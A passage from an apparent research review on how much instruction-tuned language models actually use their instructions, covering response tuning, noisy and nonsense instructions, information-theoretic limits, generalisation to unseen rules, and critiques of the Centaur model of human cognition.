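The tuned model could match the guesser's average without guessing, by doing well on some tasks and badly on others. With more data, at 200 examples per task, T5 reached 52%, about nine points above the guesser, so it had learned something beyond which answers were allowed.

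Kung and Peng repeated the experiment with definitions on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA and Alpaca. These prompts included one demonstration.

| Model | Further training | Definition at test time | Classification (exact match) | Generation (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | None | Full | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA | Full definitions | Full | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA | Simplified definitions | Simplified | 56.6 | 45.8 |
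| Alpaca | None | Full | 45.1 | 44.4 |
| Alpaca | None | Simplified | 41.7 | 34.8 |
| Alpaca | Full definitions | Full | 59.3 | 48.7 |
| Alpaca | Simplified definitions | Simplified | 56.2 | 45.7 |

With further training, simplifying the definitions lowered each model's score by about three points. Without further training, Alpaca lost 9.6 points on generation tasks, where the simplified prompt had no definition. Alpaca had already learned from its own training data to use instructions, and one demonstration was a poor substitute for a definition. Training on prompts without definitions probably taught it to make better use of the demonstration.

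The demonstrations are also the main reason for caution about the generation results, because they could show the model what to do after the researchers had deleted the definition, much as they did in Gu and colleagues' experiments. FLAN's prompts had no demonstrations, so these results do not contradict Wei and colleagues' finding. Yin and colleagues, whose largest T5 had about four times as many parameters, found that both the list of labels and the explanations of them mattered. Another limit, which Kung and Peng acknowledge but did not study, is that a pretrained model may already understand instructions to some degree.

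### Training on responses alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested what a pretrained model already has by removing the instructions from training entirely. They used two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, and 1,030 examples from LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen requests and responses. Ordinary instruction tuning raises *p(y|x)*, the probability of a response *y* given an instruction *x*. Response tuning raises only *p(y)*, the probability of the response with no instruction before it:

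*instruction tuning: minimise the average of −log p(response | instruction)*

*response tuning: minimise the average of −log p(response | empty text)*

The second method shows the model what responses look like, but not which response belongs to which instruction. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Hewitt recalls expecting the method to produce a nonsense model.

At test time, the models received normal instructions. A language model judge compared their responses with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning, with a correction for length. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the comparisons. Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title.

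| Training data | Llama 2: comparisons won | OLMo: comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The response-tuned models came close to matching the instruction-tuned ones. One possible explanation is that many responses repeat their instruction, which would let the model learn how instructions and responses are connected anyway. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that slightly under 10% of the LIMA responses begin by repeating the instruction. After they removed most of this repetition and trained OLMo again, it still won 43.3% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model.

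Their preferred explanation is that pretraining had already linked instructions to suitable responses. To test this, they took pairs of examples from Alpaca's training data and checked whether a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the other example's response, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4% after. The figures for OLMo were 74.5% and 74.3%.

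A base model can pass this test and still not follow instructions, because it may assign a higher probability to some other kind of text than to either response. In an invented example, a base model given a request for a tiramisu recipe assigns a probability of 0.002 to a recipe, 0.00001 to a cover letter and 0.3 to another request, so another request is the most likely of the three. If training makes every kind of response 1,000 times as likely relative to other text, the relative weights become 2 for the recipe, 0.01 for the letter and 0.3 for another request. The recipe is now the most likely, even though training increased the letter's weight by the same factor.

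The results for narrow tasks suggest that a model can learn to follow instructions even from a narrow range of responses. A model fine-tuned on poems wrote ordinary recipes when asked, although its fine-tuning data contained nothing like a recipe. Models fine-tuned on chess were an exception and showed little or no improvement over the base models.

Hewitt and colleagues then improved Llama 2 without any training, by adjusting its word probabilities with three handwritten rules. One rule gradually made the response more likely to end, another discouraged the model from repeating words, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts. The adjusted model won 24.4% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned one. Hewitt doubts that fine-tuning on a narrow task teaches a model these rules. The result still shows that a small change that doesn't depend on what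 the instruction means can produce some instruction following.

The ranking test is fairly easy, however, because the competing response usually concerns a different subject, so a model can often pass by matching topics. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) provides a stricter test, using response tuning on newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. Human evaluators found 84% of the responses from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma acceptable, and 90% from the 9-billion-parameter version.

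But the response-tuned models were less reliable when a request had several specific requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of the individual requirements after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning, while Gemma-2-9B met 74% and 79%. One prompt asked for questions about thermodynamics, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned Llama supplied questions and keywords, but it put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

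An and colleagues also added refusals to the training responses without including the unsafe requests that had prompted them. The models learned to refuse unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on matched pairs, though they needed more examples. Each refusal explained the safety policy behind it, so the response described the kind of request to refuse. The model still had to recognise such requests, which fits the idea that pretraining had supplied the connection between request and response.

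It is harder to say which part of pretraining supplied this ability. Developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, and Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2. OLMo gave similar results, though its developers did not intentionally include such data. But ordinary web pages contain many questions followed by answers, so a base model can learn from matched pairs without deliberate instruction tuning.

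### Training on noisy instructions

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras trained models on damaged instructions. They combined 122,806 examples from three instruction datasets and damaged 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions. They deleted common words such as "the" from some, and shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelled about a quarter of the words in others. They left the inputs and answers unchanged.

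The experiments used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. After training, the models were tested on MMLU, BBH and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the Llama results with normal test instructions.

| Model | Training | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 65.8 | 64.5 | 56.3 |
| Llama 8B | All instructions normal | 65.8 | 63.0 | 58.4 |
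| Llama 8B | All instructions damaged | 66.0 | 66.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 70B | None | 75.8 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| Llama 70B | All instructions normal | 78.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| Llama 70B | All instructions damaged | 78.6 | 81.7 | 82.0 |

Damaging every instruction made almost no difference, apart from a gain of about three points for the smaller Llama on BBH. The Qwen models were also hardly affected. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 80.6 after training on normal instructions and 80.0 on damaged ones, and the larger model scored 90.0 and 90.2 respectively.

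In a more extreme test, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every instruction of one dataset. Llama 8B scored 62.3 on BBH after this training and 60.9 after training on the original instructions. On GSM8K, it scored 58.0 with shuffled instructions and 56.0 with the originals. These gains are too close to the variation between runs to show that shuffling helped, but there is no sign that it did harm.

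Alajrami and colleagues suggest that noise stops the model from relying too heavily on particular wording. This is plausible, but the benchmarks could not have shown much harm from bad instructions, because even training on good ones had little effect. After that training, the smaller Llama's MMLU score was unchanged and its BBH score fell. The test prompts also included three to eight demonstrations, depending on the benchmark. A model could therefore do well using what it learned in pretraining, whatever the fine-tuning instructions contained.

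The results on damaged test instructions are more relevant to the claim about noise, but the gains were small. When every MMLU instruction was damaged, the larger Llama scored 72.8 after training on damaged instructions and 71.4 after training on normal ones.

Some of the GSM8K scores look wrong because they rise when more of the test instructions are damaged. After training on normal instructions, the smaller Qwen model scored 80.6 with intact test instructions, 12.6 with a quarter of them damaged, and 44.6 with all of them damaged. Between 25% and 100%, the scores rise roughly in proportion to the share damaged, as if only answers to the damaged questions counted as correct. Whatever the cause, the GSM8K scores for partly damaged test sets are not good evidence of how well the models cope with noise.

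### Nonsense instructions after training on one task

Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, trained models without instructions and then tested them with several kinds of instruction. Sequence labelling means finding particular stretches of text and classifying each one, such as marking "EU" as an organisation. The researchers trained each model on one such task at a time, with 0, 1, 5 or 10 demonstrations in every prompt, and tested it with the same number.

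The test prompts contained the normal instruction, the same words in random order, or a summary of a Monty Python sketch. With no demonstrations, adding an instruction substantially lowered the scores of models trained without instructions. The drop was smaller when the prompts included demonstrations. The gap between these models and models trained with instructions also narrowed as the number of demonstrations grew.

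Dukić's doctoral thesis, *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025), extends the comparison to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and finds the same general pattern. The table gives the baseline, which is the F1 scores of the Mistral-7B base model when both training and test prompts contained the normal instruction. F1 combines the share of marked passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that the model found.

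| Task | Classes | No demonstrations | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named people, places and organisations | 4 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Aspects of arguments about the minimum wage | 12 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 29.8 | 33.8 |
| Details in banking and hotel requests | 17 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| Roles of phrases in relation to a verb | 27 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 84.7 | 72.4 |

On the last task, models trained without instructions did better than those trained with them when the prompts had ten demonstrations. Dukić and colleagues suggest that an instruction listing 27 classes makes the prompt too long for the model to use well. But Mistral's score with the normal instruction had already fallen by 13.5 points at ten demonstrations and varied widely between runs, so it was easy to beat. The researchers also limited training prompts to 1,024 tokens, which may have truncated some of the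 longest ones.

Dukić and colleagues conclude that their method of fine-tuning with demonstrations makes models insensitive to the instruction, probably because each model learned only one task. When the instruction is the same in every example, it doesn't help the model distinguish one example from another, so the model can learn the task from the inputs and answers and store it in its parameters. The models learned a lot this way. On a separate test set for named people, places and organisations, the instruction-tuned Mistral scored 54.6 with ten demonstrations and no further training, while the base model scored 93.5 after fine-tuning.

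The models tested without demonstrations were sensitive to instructions, since their scores fell when one was added. Even the correct instruction lowered them, so the problem was the presence of unfamiliar text rather than a lack of information. The drop was limited because the software forced every answer into the right format with one of the permitted classes, so a model could not go off topic even when the prompt encouraged it.

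### What tuning adds to the base model

Most of these results make sense if the base model already connects requests with suitable answers and fine-tuning mainly makes it produce answers instead of other text. LLaMA's classification results give a rough breakdown of the gain. Training with full definitions raised its exact match by 54.8 points, from 4.4% to 59.2%. Guessing from the permitted labels alone would account for 38.3 of those points. Training with simplified definitions added another 14, presumably from the demonstration and what the model could infer about the task, and full definitions added only 2.6 more.

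The definition would probably have contributed far more if the prompt had not included a demonstration. The 2.6-point figure also applies only to classification scored by exact match, which would not detect the kind of detail that An and colleagues' models missed, such as where to put the keywords.

FLAN's result is the hardest to fit into this account. Its base model was large and had trained on web pages and dialogue, so it should have had some ability to connect instructions with answers. Yet removing the instructions from fine-tuning hurt performance substantially, whereas removing them from LIMA's training data hurt it only a little.

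The input may explain the difference. Response tuning removes everything before the response, so the model does not learn to follow any other cue. FLAN's version without instructions kept the inputs, so the model had to learn to choose a task from them. A sentence that had always led to a translation or a sentiment label during training might produce one again, even if the new instruction asked for something else. The tests also differed. FLAN had to give correct answers to set tasks, while the response-tuned models only had to write replies that a judge preferred, and a judge can prefer a reply that does not meet every requirement.

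None of these studies tested this explanation directly. A direct test would train the same base model on FLAN's tasks in three ways: with full prompts, with the inputs but no instructions, and with the outputs alone. If the model trained on outputs alone followed instructions better than the one trained on inputs and outputs, the latter's habit of choosing a task from the input would be the likely cause. If both did badly, the difference between FLAN and response tuning would more likely come from the training responses or how the researchers measured success.

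## Why unseen tasks depend more on the instruction than seen tasks

A model trained without instructions has to work out the task from the input, and a model trained with instructions can learn to do the same. If every restaurant review in the training data comes with an instruction to label its sentiment, the model can tell from the review alone what kind of answer to give, without using the instruction. Relying on the input causes problems only when a familiar kind of input comes with a new task.

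### How much an instruction can add in training

Information theory puts an upper limit on the instruction's value. Let *X* be the input, *I* the instruction, *T* the task and *Y* the correct answer. If a predictor gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, its surprise in bits is −log₂ *p*. That is 0 if the predictor was certain and 1 if it gave the answer a 50% chance. Training a language model lowers its average surprise. The instruction's average benefit, written *I(Y;I|X)*, is the amount by which the best possible predictor's surprise falls when it sees the instruction as well as the input. (Outside the brackets, *I* stands for information.)

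Assume that the instruction affects the answer only by identifying the task. It then cannot reveal more about the answer than it reveals about the task:

*I(Y;I|X) ≤ I(T;I|X) = H(T|X) − H(T|I,X) ≤ H(T|X)*

Here *H(T|X)* is the uncertainty about the task after seeing the input, and *H(T|I,X)* is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the instruction. The last step holds because uncertainty is never negative.

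| Training data | Uncertainty about the task, given the input | Chance of guessing the task from the input |
|---|---|---|
| Each task has its own input format | 0 bits | 100% |
| Two tasks share a format, 90 to 10 | 0.47 bits | 90% |
| Ten tasks share a format equally | 3.32 bits | 10% |

The middle figure is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, and the last is log₂ 10.

This derivation is the report's own, but robotics researchers have published similar ones. *LangForce* (2026) states that, once the camera image is known, a robot's actions and its command can share no more information than the remaining uncertainty about the command. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) argues that this uncertainty is usually tiny, because a typical recording pairs many images with one command. When a task has several instructions, measuring uncertainty about the task instead of the wording gives a tighter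 limit. With ten equally common templates, 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the wording remain even if the input fully determines the task, but knowing which template was used does not improve the answer.

The true benefit can be well below the limit. Ten yes-or-no tasks that share a format leave 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the task, but the instruction's benefit can't exceed 1 bit, since a yes-or-no answer contains no more than that. Even when the limit is zero, the model may still use its instruction. When the input and the instruction both reveal the task, the model may learn to use either one, and a word like "Translate" may be the easier cue. Pretraining may also have given it some tendency to follow instructions.

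By the same reasoning, seen tasks should depend heavily on the instruction when they share an input. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), three robot policies scored zero when given the wrong command for ten tasks sharing one scene, while one of them still succeeded 96% of the time where the scene identified the task. *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022) found something similar with a model that turns texts into vectors for comparison. Training without instructions worked well when the data contained only symmetric tasks, which compare two texts of the same kind, or only asymmetric ones, such as matching questions to passages. Training on both without instructions hurt performance, and adding the instructions let the model benefit from both. A model therefore needs the instruction more when the input identifies the task poorly, and novelty matters because it makes the input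 misleading.

A model can also fail to work out the task from the input because it has too little training data. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021), models classified sequences by rules that depended on four hidden values. When the prompt left out these values, accuracy fell as the number of tasks grew, to 62.2% at 500 tasks. The training set stayed the same size, so more tasks meant fewer examples of each. Expanding it to 50,000 examples raised accuracy to 87.1% on the same 500 tasks, so the sequences already contained much of the information about the task.

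### A new task for a familiar input

Suppose a model has been trained only to label the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and a user asks it to count the dishes in "The soup was cold and the waiter forgot our order". The right answer is 1. If random characters replace the request, the model falls back on its training and writes "negative". It would also write "negative" if random characters replaced a request for the sentiment, and that answer would be right. The corruption therefore causes an error only on the unseen task, even though the model gives the same output in both cases.

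Greater dependence on the instruction therefore does not mean that the model gives it more weight. If the habit is strong enough, the model will write "negative" even when the request to count dishes is intact. Corrupting the request then cannot lower the score, which is already zero. The score on an unseen task can drop sharply only if the model can follow the correct instruction.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, measured how often this habit prevails over a clear request. They asked Qwen3.5 models of five sizes to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their failure rate counts only items that the model answered correctly when asked normally:

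*failure rate = share of those items on which the model still gives the usual answer*

On three multiple-choice datasets, the 0.8-billion-parameter model failed on 96%, 80% and 71% of such items, while the 27-billion-parameter model failed on 4%, 1% and 1%. A model picking one of the four options at random would fail on about 25%, so the smallest model was still doing the usual task. Size did not always help, since on the arithmetic dataset MultiArith the largest model was the most accurate but reverted to the original answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one.

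Much larger models also keep acting without a task description when the context suggests what to do next. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of agents partway through household chores, simulated science experiments and online shopping, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The prompt explicitly allowed the models to ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol instead took an ordinary action in 81% of its responses in the household setting, 37% in the science setting and 95% in the shopping setting. The household rate was 99.7% when the earlier steps suggested a definite next step, such as putting down an object the agent had just carried to a shelf, and 28.9% when a choice was still open.

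The same limit applies to each step an agent takes. An agent's past actions reveal a good deal about its goal, and if they also make the next action predictable, the task description adds little. To see whether training encourages models to neglect the description, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, on recorded episodes with the full task in every prompt. As training went on, the models' attention to the words of the task fell overall and their attention to the current observation rose.

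Attention is only indirect evidence, because later words in the prompt can carry information about the task. Liu and colleagues therefore also swapped the task for one that made the recorded action wrong. In most settings, the models repeated that action more often late in training than early on. One Qwen3-8B model, told to put two phones in a safe, restated the task correctly in its reasoning and then put a phone in a drawer. Some of the increase may reflect better imitation, since a model that rarely produced the recorded action before fine-tuning would have had little to repeat.

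Results from the proposed remedy more firmly support the idea that models need the instruction more in unfamiliar settings. The remedy penalizes the model whenever swapping the task for a similar one changes its predictions less than it did before fine-tuning. With this penalty, average success in settings unlike the training data rose from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

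### Learning to apply an unseen rule

A model that uses its instructions can still fail on new tasks if it has learned instructions as names for operations it has practised. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) studied this in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* with a simple, fully controlled task. Each prompt contains a rule and a string of letters, and the model must apply the rule to the first place where it fits. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". The rule is the instruction and the string is the input, so the researchers could vary them independently.

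One study trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples each. The training sets ranged from a few rules applied to thousands of strings to many rules applied to a handful each. The study then tested the models on 100,000 examples using rules that were not in the training data. Models trained on fewer than about 300 rules never learned to apply unseen ones, although they had seen each training rule more than 3,000 times. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules.

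The information limit cannot explain this jump. Even if the string gave no clue to the rule, the uncertainty would rise only from 8.2 bits with 300 equally common rules to 10 bits with 1,000, so the instruction's potential value hardly changes despite the complete change in behaviour. A more likely explanation is that a model can memorise 200 replacements and use the rule only to look up the right one, which fails for unseen rules. As the number of rules grows, memorising becomes less practical and learning the general operation becomes the better solution. The experiments did not test this directly, for example by giving the models corrupted versions of familiar rules.

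In a variation, some rules did not apply to the string, and the model had to copy the string unchanged. Models trained on few rules copied every string when given an unseen rule, so they were right whenever the rule did not apply. If the rule did not apply in half the test examples, such a model would score 50% without ever applying an unseen rule.

The threshold depends on the training strings. In an expanded version of the study, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), the researchers varied how often the pattern appeared in the training strings, then tested the models on strings with 1 to 20 occurrences. With one occurrence per training string, 1,000 rules gave 41% accuracy and 2,000 gave 71%. With a mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 occurrences, 1,000 rules gave 94%.

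The kind of rule mattered as well as the number. Some models trained only on rules with a rigid structure, such as "aaabbb → bbbccc", where each letter appears three times in a row. They could apply unseen rules with the same structure but scored zero on rules with a looser structure. Training on a mixture of repeated, periodic and mirrored patterns solved this problem if there were enough rules. An unseen rule can therefore have a familiar structure, or it can be unseen in a much stronger sense because its structure is also new.

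Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial task leaves out the knowledge a model gains in pretraining, but they also tried a harder version on the pretrained Llama-2-7B. The model had to replace a word and encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters through the alphabet. After training on few rules, it too succeeded only at copying sentences to which the rule did not apply. In *ONLY-IF* (2024), they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 50,000 algebra problems, each with a rule such as *a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b)*. Its accuracy on unseen rules rose as the training problems covered more rules, even though the number of problems stayed the same.

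### The same sentences as a seen and an unseen task

Seen and unseen tasks usually have different inputs, and some inputs are harder than others. To remove this difference, Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, used the same sentences for an unseen task and a seen one. The unseen task was relation extraction, where the model names the relation between two people or things in a sentence, such as employee and employer. None of the six models had trained on it. The seen task was a multiple-choice question about which statement follows from the sentence, a format all six had seen in training.

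Ni and colleagues tested four wordings of each instruction, three of which they added, on 1,000 inputs per dataset. The table gives the average F1 score for question answering, followed by the score for relation extraction.

| Model | TACRED | RETACRED | TACREV | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 51.6 → 55.7 | 65.1 → 50.6 | 53.7 → 56.8 | 35.6 → 30.9 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 53.2 → 49.1 | 66.8 → 49.8 | 51.5 → 51.3 | 35.0 → 16.1 |
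| T0++ 11B | 33.5 → 27.1 | 47.0 → 31.5 | 32.1 → 25.7 | 2.6 → 17.6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 25.5 → 19.0 | 42.7 → 18.5 | 26.5 → 20.0 | 0.6 → 5.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 31.3 → 18.2 | 38.2 → 36.2 | 31.9 → 19.5 | 4.7 → 5.4 |
| WizardLM 13B | 27.3 → 22.1 | 48.2 → 27.6 | 27.0 → 22.7 | 5.1 → 6.7 |

The unseen version scored lower in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The comparisons are not all independent, because RETACRED and TACREV are corrected versions of TACRED. Four of the six exceptions are on SemEval, where the multiple-choice version had 19 options and most models could hardly do it.

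For the stronger models (the two Flan-T5 models and T0++), wording also made more difference on the unseen task, relation extraction. The standard deviation across wordings was higher for that task in 11 of 12 comparisons and equal in the other. For Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, it was lower in eight of 12, but Ni and colleagues give these results little weight because the scores were so poor. Some of the reported numbers are also wrong. Alpaca's SemEval average of 0.6 has a standard deviation of 2.2, which is impossible for four scores that cannot be negative.

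The sentences stayed the same, but the instruction, the labels and the form of the answer all changed together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction. The multiple-choice version spells out each option, as in "Richard Gage is the employee of American Institute of Architects", while relation extraction lists codes such as "per:employee_of". Every wording was also valid, so the results measure sensitivity to paraphrase and do not show what happens when the instruction is useless.

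### Removing the instruction from both kinds of task

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would give one model another task's instruction, random words, random characters and a repeated character, and compare how much each one hurts performance on seen and unseen tasks. The closest experiment is in *InstructBLIP*, where Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model that describes images and answers questions about them. They trained it on 13 datasets in three ways: with instructions, with no instructions, and with a short tag such as "Visual question answering:VQAv2".

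All three versions did about equally well on the training tasks. On eight datasets held out of training, the version with instructions did much better, while the others only matched the model they started from. Five of the eight came from types of task absent from training, such as questions about videos. The result fits the argument well, since training may have required the model only to distinguish images with a question from images without one, which is easy.

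A detail of how Dai and colleagues tested their models supports this reading. They gave instructions even to the version trained without them, except when the task was to describe an image, because that version did better with the image alone. It had learned to describe images that came with no text, so it may have treated an added instruction as a question. But as with FLAN, its lower scores on held-out tasks may be partly because it had not been given instructions before.

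InstructBLIP normally sends the instruction both to its language model and to the component that selects features from the image. When Dai and colleagues retrained it with the instruction going only to the language model, the average score on four training datasets fell by about 5% in the version built on Flan-T5 and 2% in the version built on Vicuna. On five held-out datasets, the average fell by about 11% in both versions.

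The types of task may partly explain this difference. Two of the four training datasets ask for image descriptions, where the instruction adds little. But all five held-out datasets contain questions, which this model receives as part of its instruction. In the Vicuna version, more than half of the drop in held-out scores came from one dataset, the video questions in iVQA, where the score fell from 52.2 to 36.8.

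### Low scores, new labels and hidden overlap

Unseen tasks usually start from a lower score, so they have less room to fall and should look less sensitive to the instruction when the drop is measured in points. A low score could still exaggerate the effect if the model has such a weak grasp of the task that any disturbance leads it to a wrong answer. A weak grasp alone cannot explain why Gu and colleagues' swap brought scores on tasks with fixed labels almost to zero, because a model that still used the right labels would often be right by chance. It could explain smaller drops.

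Two methods help separate competence from instruction following. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) records whether an answer is of the right type for the instruction, even if it is wrong, so a model gets credit for attempting a task it can't do. Farajidizaji and Raina exclude from their failure rate the items the model could not answer in the first place. Even so, their smallest model ignored most of the unusual requests. Applying either method to corrupted instructions on matched seen and unseen tasks would show how much of the difference comes from competence.

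Unfamiliar labels are a stronger rival explanation. Guessing among the permitted labels matched the performance of Kung and Peng's lightly tuned T5, so a corruption that hides new labels can greatly reduce performance whether or not the model understood the rest of the instruction. *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners* (2022) tested models with 20 pairs of answer words. Models with ordinary instruction tuning tended to do best with words that had been labels in their training. A model trained in reverse, to predict the instruction from the input and a proposed answer, did much better with new labels.

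New labels cannot be the whole explanation, because irrelevant templates also sharply lowered T0++'s zero-shot accuracy on entailment, where it could answer only with the familiar labels "yes" and "no".

Overlap between the unseen tasks and the training data should usually make the model depend less on the instruction, because it can succeed without it. Such overlap can remain even when whole categories of tasks are held out, as in Wang and colleagues' work. When Wei and colleagues varied the number of training clusters, FLAN's average score on three held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven clusters. More varied training may have taught the model to use instructions better, but each new cluster also made it more likely that some of the training data resembled the test tasks.

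Overlap in format may also explain why the wrong instruction lowered Flan-T5's performance so little in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Even when the task was new, the model had already been trained to choose from a list of options.

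## Centaur told to always answer J

Centaur is a model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Its prompt includes a record of what the person has already done in the task. When Liu and Ding replaced the instruction with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur still predicted people's choices fairly well. They concluded that it does not truly understand instructions, but a model that did understand them could have produced much the same result by using the record in the prompt.

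### Predicting the next choice

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur and its training data, Psych-101. The dataset contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions first and then every trial in order. In one experiment, people choose between two slot machines, and the text includes lines such as "You press <<C>> and get –8 points." Double angle brackets enclose every choice.

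Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these sessions to create Centaur. Only the human choices counted toward the training loss, so Centaur learned to predict each bracketed choice from everything before it, including the participant's earlier choices.

The score is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over choices. This is the surprise measure from the previous section, with natural logarithms (ln) instead of base 2. If the model gave the person's choice a probability of 90%, it scores 0.11 on that trial. A probability of 50% scores 0.69 and 10% scores 2.30, so lower is better. Guessing at random among *k* options scores ln *k*. The model is scored on the probability it gave to what the person did, even if that was a mistake.

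The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. A cognitive model is a set of equations for one kind of experiment. It might describe how a win changes the value a person places on a slot machine. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment.

Part of Centaur's advantage probably came from seeing each participant's earlier choices, which could reveal that person's habits. The cognitive models used the same parameters for every participant. For two experiments, Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict each response without the earlier choices, and it did only about as well as the cognitive models.

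### Removing or replacing the instruction

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) was the first paper to test how much Centaur relies on the task. In one experiment, people judge a value from several cues. Xie and Zhu deleted the cues from the prompt and kept only two sentences of instruction and the participant's numerical answers. Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models without a description of the psychological task, but it underperformed on other tasks when the earlier choices were missing. Xie and Zhu suggest that it may have learned a shortcut based on patterns in people's choices.

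Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, thought that Centaur might still have inferred the task from the remaining text, so they tested three harsher changes.

| Condition | Instruction | Record of trials | Tasks on which Centaur beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction free | None | Complete | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instruction | Always output J after "<<" | Complete | 4 of 4 |
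| Context free | None | Choices only, such as "<<J>>" | 2 of 4 |

The misleading instruction told the model to ignore meaning and grammar and said that this rule took precedence over all others. Since "<<" comes before every choice, a model that followed the instruction would answer J on every trial.

With the misleading instruction or none, Centaur also beat the untuned Llama on two of the four tasks. But on every task, it did significantly better with the original prompt than in any of the three conditions. Liu and Ding acknowledge that Centaur is therefore sensitive to its context, and suggest that the original prompts may have helped because they resemble its training data. They conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate responses.

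### A weak standard of comparison

Liu and Ding expected that, without the instruction, a model that understood the task would fall to around chance and do worse than the cognitive models. But Centaur could lose a lot of accuracy and still outperform the cognitive models, because they tested it on the four tasks where its lead was largest.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, reran Centaur on the same tasks. The table shows the negative log-likelihoods they obtained for Centaur and the scores Binz and colleagues published for the other models. For the last column, the prompt contained only the choices and a minimal statement of the permitted responses.

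| Task | Guessing | Cognitive model | Llama, full prompt | Centaur, full prompt | Centaur, no instruction | Centaur, choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 30 options with related rewards | 3.40 | 2.76 | 2.45 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 |
| Judging a value from several cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| Deciding which trees to plant | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
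| Learning several reward tasks | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

On the tree-planting task, the cognitive model did worse than random guessing, so beating it without an instruction is no evidence of where Centaur's predictions come from. On the judgement task, the cognitive model had all the cues but scored only about as well as Centaur did from the answers alone.

A cognitive model also receives no instructions. Its equations already contain the structure of the task, and corrupting Centaur's prompt doesn't change them. It is more useful to compare Centaur's own scores with and without the instruction, which differ only slightly on all four tasks. On tree planting, the difference disappears in the rerun, where Centaur scored 0.49 even with the full prompt, whereas Binz and colleagues had reported 0.38. Oh and Gobet used newer software and could not identify the cause of such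 discrepancies, so the effect Liu and Ding found on this task may not be robust.

### Predicting a person and obeying an order

Even without the instruction, a reader can infer much of the task from the record. In Liu and Ding's tree-planting example, a tree with a leafiness of 4 and a branchiness of 1 appears in the North garden. The participant presses J, gets no points, and learns that accepting the tree would have earned 50. From this, the reader can work out that J rejects a tree, that points are the goal, and that leafy trees may do well in the North garden. A few more trials would make the rule clearer. There is no reason to expect this reader to predict at chance.

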